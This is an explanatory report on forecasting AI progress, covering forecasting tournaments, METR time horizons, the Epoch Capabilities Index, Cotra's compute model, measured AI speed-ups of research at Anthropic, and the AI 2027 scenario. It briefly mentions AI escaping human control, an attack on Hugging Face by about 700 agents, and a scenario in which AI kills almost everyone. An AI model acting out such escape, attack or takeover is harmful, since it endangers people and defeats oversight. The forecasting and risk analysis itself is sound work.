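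### AI systems as forecasters

AI has recently become good at forecasting, but it has been less accurate than professional forecasters in tournaments run by Metaculus. Bots in these tournaments answer some of the same questions as the professionals, without seeing the professionals' answers. A score of zero means that the two sides are equally accurate, and a negative score means that the bots are less accurate. Metaculus reported that a team of the ten best bots scored about −20 against ten professionals in the second quarter of 2025, compared with −11.3 three quarters earlier, so if anything the bots had been falling further behind.

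A year later, the bots had nearly caught up. The professionals still won in spring 2026, but by a small margin, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. They answered about a third of the questions that the bots did. The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to both people and AI. In the season that Scott Alexander covered in July in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the top two places and an AI came third. Each Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects who wins, and Alexander judged that people and AI were in a "statistical dead heat".

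The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion from a different set of questions. Some of these questions come from forecasting platforms, and entrants can see the current market price, which combines many people's forecasts. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An entrant could do well on such questions by staying close to the market price.

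That wouldn't help much with AGI, where the crowd's accuracy is itself in doubt. The questions that bots have mastered are also short-term. One in the spring Metaculus tournament was about where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is correct. Researchers also can't test a current model's long-range forecasting with questions from 2016, because its training data contain the answers.

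Bots may still improve long-range forecasting indirectly. They can answer thousands of questions, revise their answers every day, and easily combine many attempts, though none of this gives them information about 2036 that people lack. Combining attempts can improve a bot's forecasts, much as the median of a human crowd beats most of its members. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of the winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts.

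### How error grows with distance

The 2022 tournament allows a rough comparison, because the same groups forecast results that arrived at different times. On average, experts gave a 30% chance to the three results that arrived after about two years, and 8.6% to the Olympiad gold that arrived after about three. Superforecasters gave 12% and 2.3%. Both groups were less accurate over the longer period, but the evidence for that period is a single contest, and a gold medal may have been harder to foresee than a test score over any period.

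The errors in one-year forecasts varied too much to suggest a fixed limit on how far ahead forecasters can see. The 2025 benchmark forecasts were good, but the 2022 forecast for MATH was as bad as any of the three-year forecasts. Forecasters had more evidence in 2025. When Hypermind's forecasters considered MATH, researchers had tested only a few models on it and all had done badly, so there was hardly any trend to extend. Forecasts that extend a trend can still miss if its pace changes, as the revenue forecasts did.

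There is also less evidence than the number of settled forecasts suggests. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated that would have missed all four. An event with an 8% chance should happen about once in 12 attempts, so we can't tell from one gold medal whether Christiano's 8% was unreasonable or he was unlucky. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. None of these contests has produced a scored probability for AI ten years ahead.

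Accurate short-range forecasts also don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. In the tournament, people's accuracy on settled questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

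## Turning measured trends into a date

The typical forecaster in the 2022 tournament did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. To produce a timeline with the same rule, a forecaster measures some ability, works out how fast it is growing, and calculates when it will reach a level that matters. The best-known attempts use METR's time horizon for software tasks.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

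METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and times them. They usually have the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people typically attempt each task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

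Next, the AI system attempts every task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. The set that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, and the longest take people more than 20 hours.

AI systems fail more often as tasks get longer. METR describes this with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

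Here t is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t equals H. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the H and β that best match the passes and failures, and can then calculate the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is H × (1/4)^(1/β).

In December 2025 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58, which determines the rest of the curve.

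| Length of task for a person | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 40 hours | 22% |
| 167 hours | 11% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, and the AI usually works much faster than a person would. Its chance of success varies from one five-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

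### How fast the horizon grows

Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months and noted that growth might have sped up. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more long tasks.

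| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A forecaster could therefore choose a doubling time anywhere from three to seven months using one organisation's data. Some of the apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper.

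A single model can also change the estimated doubling time. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) compared the best models at the end of 2024 and 2025 and found that the horizon had grown from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes, a doubling every 5.8 months. With Opus 4.5 as the end point, the doubling time for the same year falls to 4.3 months.

The recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January update, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand it quickly while it was a small part of their spending, but it can't grow faster than the total budget for long.

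Growth in horizons also depends on how fast computing power grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in horizons and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, horizons that had doubled every 131 days would double about every 285 days.

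### The crossing formula

If the horizon doubles every d months, the date on which it reaches a threshold H* from today's level H0 is:

date = now + d × log2(H*/H0)

The logarithm counts the doublings. Going from 5 hours to 40 is an eightfold increase, or three doublings.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses this method to date four thresholds: a skilled person's working day, week, month and year. The table shows the dates calculated from a horizon of five hours in December 2025.

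| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (8 hours) | 0.7 | 5 months: May 2026 | 3 months: March 2026 |
| Week (40 hours) | 3.0 | 21 months: September 2027 | 12 months: December 2026 |
| Month (167 hours) | 5.1 | 35 months: November 2028 | 20 months: August 2027 |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | 61 months: January 2031 | 35 months: November 2028 |

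A tenfold error in the threshold moves the forecast date by only one to two years. If a forecaster uses 167 hours but the level that matters is 1,670 hours, reaching it takes 3.3 more doublings, so the forecast date is too early by 13 months at the faster rate or 23 months at the slower one. A tenfold error in today's horizon moves the date by the same amount.

Doubling times of four and seven months lead to vastly different levels after ten years, but the dates they give for reaching the work-month threshold are only 15 months apart. The gap widens for more distant thresholds, from two months for a working day to more than two years for a working year.

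The growth rate is also easier to measure than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, recalculates METR's results with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. By the crossing formula, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by five to eight months. METR may also have timed more-skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that would change the slope and that the analysis couldn't test for.

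### What happened in 2026

The horizon grew faster than either projection. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, twice the horizon of the previous leader, an OpenAI model released two months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

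| Date | Projected at 7 months | Projected at 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 6 hours | 7 hours | 12 hours |
| May 2026 | 8 hours | 12 hours | about 16 hours |
| December 2026 | 16 hours | 40 hours | beyond the range of these tasks |

From December to May the horizon doubled about every three months. But the measurements are very noisy. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its true horizon in February could have been on either projected line.

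By May the test was too easy to measure the best models well. To find a system's limit, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for the system, but METR had only 31 that take people eight hours or more. People had completed just five of those under timed conditions. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

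Near that limit, statistical choices matter a great deal. METR (2026) reanalysed its own results as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved the 50% point towards longer tasks. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

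METR published a replacement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Growth is still exponential on tasks that a program can mark, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

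Benjamin Todd, one of the forecasters whose dates FutureSearch tracks, estimated that the best available models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to the four-month projection for December 2026. However, he got his estimate by converting Anthropic's internal capability scores into task lengths, not by measuring task lengths directly.

Starting again from 16 hours in May 2026, the formula gives April 2028 as the date for a work-month if the doubling time is seven months, and around the end of June 2027 if it is four months. If the three-month doubling time of early 2026 continued, the date would be March 2027.

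### Succeeding half the time

All these dates are for a system that fails half the time. In December 2025 the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which is 8.5 doublings short of a work-month. Requiring 80% reliability therefore adds 14 to 24 months, which moves the range from 2027–2028 to 2028–2030.

The gap between the two horizons has since narrowed. In May the new Anthropic model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon, compared with a tenth before. Part of the narrowing may be due to METR's correction in March of a statistical mistake that had lowered its 80% estimates.

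How much reliability matters depends on the danger. A hacker who can try again may need only one success. By the curve above, Opus 4.5 had an 11% chance of completing a 167-hour task, so ten independent attempts would give it about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. If it always failed on particular tasks, as GPT-5 did, trying again would help much less. By contrast, a company that left an AI system to run a research project unattended would want it to succeed far more than 80% of the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, since measuring it accurately would take many more tasks.

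### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success. The people who do them are new to the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. In most jobs, workers already know the background, deal with other people and often have to decide what needs doing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of agents working on the company's own research rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

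Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures discredit the usual extrapolations. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. By the crossing formula, a 33-fold gap delays the date by 20 to 35 months.

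Some of that gap comes from measuring task length differently. Naam notes that a specialist might finish a METR task in as little as a tenth of the time an outsider needs. An OpenAI task that takes a researcher two hours could then count as 20 hours on METR's scale, which would leave only a three- or fourfold gap to explain.

Naam also thinks the gap is growing, and a rough calculation from OpenAI's figures partly supports him. Fitting METR's curve to the two groups of tasks puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are fragile, particularly at 80%, because they rest on just two groups of tasks. But they suggest how AI could stay close to the trend at a 50% success rate while improving very little at work people can safely leave to it.

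Judgement is even harder to extrapolate. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, which would leave the formula without a doubling time.

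Doubling times also differ between abilities. *Think Fast* (2026) measured what models can do without first writing out their reasoning. In that case, the horizon doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject, which is much slower than the trend for software agents.

### Abrupt gains

Trend extrapolation assumes continuity, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so it can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Even when average performance improves smoothly, the ability to do a particular task can appear almost all at once. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at a METR task that involved training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, passed every attempt. On another task, finding a formula that fits a set of data, the success rate went from 0% to 83%, while the overall time horizon only slightly more than doubled.

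Arithmetic alone can produce such jumps. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds at the whole task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who recorded only whether the system succeeded would see almost no ability and then, after a modest improvement in each step, a great deal. Measuring the individual steps would give more warning.

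METR's average smooths out these jumps by combining hundreds of tasks. It is less useful for predicting one particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of computer system.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

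This easy stretch does not fully explain the fast growth since 2023, because growth stayed fast on the harder tasks. The best model had already passed the easy stretch by December 2024, with a horizon of 41 minutes, and the best horizon reached 16 hours 17 months later, doubling every 3.7 months. We don't know whether the same relationship holds for tasks that take weeks.

### Choosing the threshold

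Nobody knows which value of H* is dangerous. A work-month, or 167 hours, is a convenient reference point, but no one has shown that a system with that horizon could escape human control, or that one with a 100-hour horizon couldn't.

The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that some kinds of harm don't require a long time horizon. About 700 agents took part, at a time when METR's highest published horizon estimate was around 16 hours. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the horizon understates what a large group of agents can do when they can divide up the work. It is also a poor guide to the laboratory skills that a biological weapon requires.

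Although the formula tolerates small errors, a large error in the dangerous level can still move the date by years. If that level could be anywhere between 16 and 2,000 hours, the range covers seven doublings, or 28 to 49 months. Counting from May 2026, the crossing date could be any time from that month to the middle of 2030. This range doesn't include the uncertainty about real work or the possibility that growth speeds up or slows down.

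### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters can also extend a trend in a broader measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. It uses a statistical method from educational testing to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty together. Researchers can add harder benchmarks to the scale as models master the old ones. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that an index score is harder to interpret than a task length. Someone who has never heard of METR can make sense of a 16-hour horizon but not a score of 174.

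Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Since the index rises in a roughly straight line, its crossing formula needs no logarithm:

date = now + (target score − current score) / points gained per year

Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This matches METR's doubling time since 2023, but the match is partly expected because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

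Under this rule, the 80% horizon, which was about three hours in May 2026, would reach a work-month after a gain of 29 points. At 14 points a year, that would happen in mid-2028. If every leading developer's score rose 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates Anthropic's internal index has done since October 2025, it would happen in mid-2027.

The latest scores are above the trend. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, up from the previous high of 169, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. Five points would normally take more than four months. Choosing a dangerous score is even harder than choosing a dangerous horizon, however. The two leading models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

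### Cotra's model of computing power

In 2020, before there were time horizons to extrapolate, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a draft model of when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the date on estimates of how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

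She based the amount of computation on biology, so people call the model "biological anchors". A human brain may perform the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations per second. A person takes about a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years, to grow up and learn a profession, so her low anchor was 10^24 calculations. Her high anchor was the computation done by all the animal brains in the course of evolution, about 10^41. She placed estimates for training a neural network comparable to the brain between these two, and they were larger if the network had to learn from tasks with slow feedback. She gave each anchor a weight, then combined them with forecasts of cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets to get a median date of about 2050.

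The logic is the same as in the crossing formula, with computation in place of task length. But her low and high anchors differed by a factor of 10^17, or about 56 doublings, so even if affordable computation doubled every year, they would give dates about 56 years apart. The median therefore depended heavily on how she weighted the anchors, which was a matter of judgement.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. Much of the change came from lowering the threshold, because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks, such as predicting the next word, would be sufficient, which reduced the computation required. Fast progress in the meantime, including in writing code, also supported an earlier date.

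Cotra, who now works at METR, acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her more recent forecasts have also been too slow. By November 2026 she was saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine reported that most people in the AI safety community still expected extreme risks to be a few years away. Cotra was describing a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, which would keep shortening the doubling time that the crossing formula treats as fixed.

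## When AI speeds up AI research

Most of the data behind the crossing formula's doubling times come from years when people did nearly all the work of improving AI. If AI takes over much of that work, a line fitted to past progress will give dates that are too late. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involvement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

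### When the feedback accelerates

Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out, which counteracts the feedback. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out when the feedback would outweigh this effect. Let r be the number of times software efficiency (how much AI ability a company gets out of a fixed set of chips) doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

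To see why, suppose researchers have just doubled the total effort. Software is now 2^r times as efficient, so the same chips can do 2^r times as much research per month. The next doubling of total effort requires twice as much work as the last one. Therefore:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2 / 2^r

The table shows how long successive doublings of total effort take if the first takes 12 months.

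| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 20.9 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 6.9 |

A small difference in r therefore determines whether the process gradually slows down or keeps speeding up. Eth and Davidson compared past improvements in algorithms with the growth of research effort and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but the data are inconclusive. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

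A shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration even if r is above 1. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing one set of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers, with no extra chips for experiments, raises useful research effort by only 41%, which is half a doubling. Acceleration would then require r × 0.5 > 1, so r would have to be above 2.

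Eth and Davidson think there are ways around this, such as running smaller experiments and choosing them better. Training a large model from scratch takes months, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another, but they don't think this would necessarily prevent a runaway process. Nobody has watched AI do all the research with a fixed supply of chips, so these arguments remain theoretical.

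In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for a think tank called the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but think it is less clear how much that would speed up improvements in AI's abilities.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research today comes from one company, Anthropic. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and figures on how much code employees produced. They also held about 15 interviews, according to the long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating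 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to the report, quoted in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

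METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the confidence interval. Its staff disagreed, but most of those on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

That range makes a large difference to a timeline. A threshold that was four years away at the old pace is about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, two years at 1.9 times and 16 months at three times. If the pace starts at 1.9 times the old one and doubles every year, the threshold is also about 16 months away.

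METR was confident that training on more chips didn't explain the faster progress, because the growth of training compute had not sped up. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called the figure uncertain. If that estimate is right, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72.

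Most of the help came from AI assisting people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself, though METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more. We can't infer r from the 1.9 figure, because Eth and Davidson's condition applies when AI does the research, and people still direct it at Anthropic.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithmic ideas. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

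### What could make the estimate wrong

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes its list of reasons for doubt. The acceleration could be smaller than it appears because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. A low starting rate makes a normal rate look fast. The acceleration could also be larger, since some growth rates had risen again recently and the index had sometimes understated how much models improved at real work.

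Better training methods may also have caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The best explanation was that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed a separate trend that was two to three times steeper. Such models could have been developed without any help from AI. METR accepts that other causes were probably responsible for much of the acceleration in late 2025, and thinks AI's contribution grew afterwards.

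The evidence from released models is also weaker. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at these models could argue that one exceptional system, Claude Mythos, caused a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, and METR knew them as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and including the newest internal results raised it to 1.9.

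Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on redacted material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

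The reason is plausible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It also contradicted Anthropic, concluding in a companion review that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

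### How 12-fold productivity can mean a doubling

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

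Both numbers could be right, because AI doesn't speed up everything an AI company does. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

If f is 50%, the overall speed-up is 1.85, and it reaches 1.9 when f is about 52%. The table gives the speed-up for other values of f.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share goes 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Takes no time at all |
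|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 52% | 1.76 | 1.91 | 2.08 |
| 75% | 2.67 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 4.00 | 5.71 | 10.00 |

If AI helps with 52% of the work, raising its productivity gain on that share from 6-fold to 12-fold barely affects the overall speed of research, and even doing that share instantly would only slightly more than double it. Extending AI's help from half of the work to three quarters would do much more. Forecasters should therefore pay more attention to which parts of research AI still can't do than to how fast it does the others.

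This arithmetic shows that the two figures are compatible, but it isn't evidence for either. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. Employees may also use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. In METR's 2026 survey of how people use AI at work, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of the work. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

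Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output under all the standard economic models he tried.

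In one common model, eight times as much code multiplies total output by 8 to the power of coding's share of the job, so output doubles if coding is a third of the job. But this result depends on the quality of the code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with him. It is also a result for individual researchers, who still have to share the company's chips.

### Who expected a smaller speed-up

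METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Research has diminishing returns and depends heavily on computing power, the team explained in its report, so without extra chips, other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

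In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected to a fourfold productivity figure that Anthropic appeared to endorse. Almost no information about the survey behind the figure was public, and a real fourfold gain would justify radically shorter timelines. *My picture of the present in AI*, from about the same time, estimated that AI had sped up engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic by 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Engineering is only one part of research, so the effect on overall progress would have been smaller.

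In August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. Six months later, METR found something close to this happening at Anthropic.

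### Google DeepMind's contrary report

In October 2026, while METR was still at Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

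Google's public statements about recursive self-improvement haven't been consistent. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called it a major factor in the company's recent gains.

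Kavukcuoglu and the October report might both be right. If progress was about to slow because new ideas were getting harder to find, AI's help could have been a major factor in keeping it on trend without accelerating it. He may also have been describing later models, since Google released several between mid-October and mid-November. Or he may have been using the term loosely to mean ordinary AI assistance.

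The two companies measured themselves with different indices, and METR examined only one of them. Anthropic may have used AI more effectively, or started from a slower trend. Either way, Anthropic's 1.9 shouldn't be applied to the whole industry. But the timeline for the first dangerous system depends mostly on the fastest company, so one company's acceleration can bring the date forward even if its rivals don't speed up.

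### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast built around this feedback is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The speed-ups below are for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more chips.

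| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help people write code and run experiments | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Match top experts at research engineering | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human programmers | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Outperform the best human AI researchers | 50 times |

In the scenario, superintelligence follows within months. It has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone, and another in which people slow down long enough to keep control.

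Mowshowitz judges that METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of this schedule. Comparing the two requires separating out the improvement in algorithms, because METR measured total progress, which includes the effect of more computing power. The estimate for time horizons cited earlier attributes 46% of normal progress to better algorithms. If that share is right and computing power supplies the rest at an unchanged rate, algorithms must improve about three times as fast as normal for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast. Counting only the part of the speedup that METR attributes to AI gives about 2.6 times. The scenario reaches threefold in January 2027, so Anthropic may have been around three months early. If total progress was really only 1.3 times as fast, algorithms were improving about 1.7 times as fast, and Anthropic was behind schedule.

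### The model and its revisions

AI 2027 never presented 2027 as its authors' median date for AGI. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected AGI later. By November 2025, his median had moved to around 2030.

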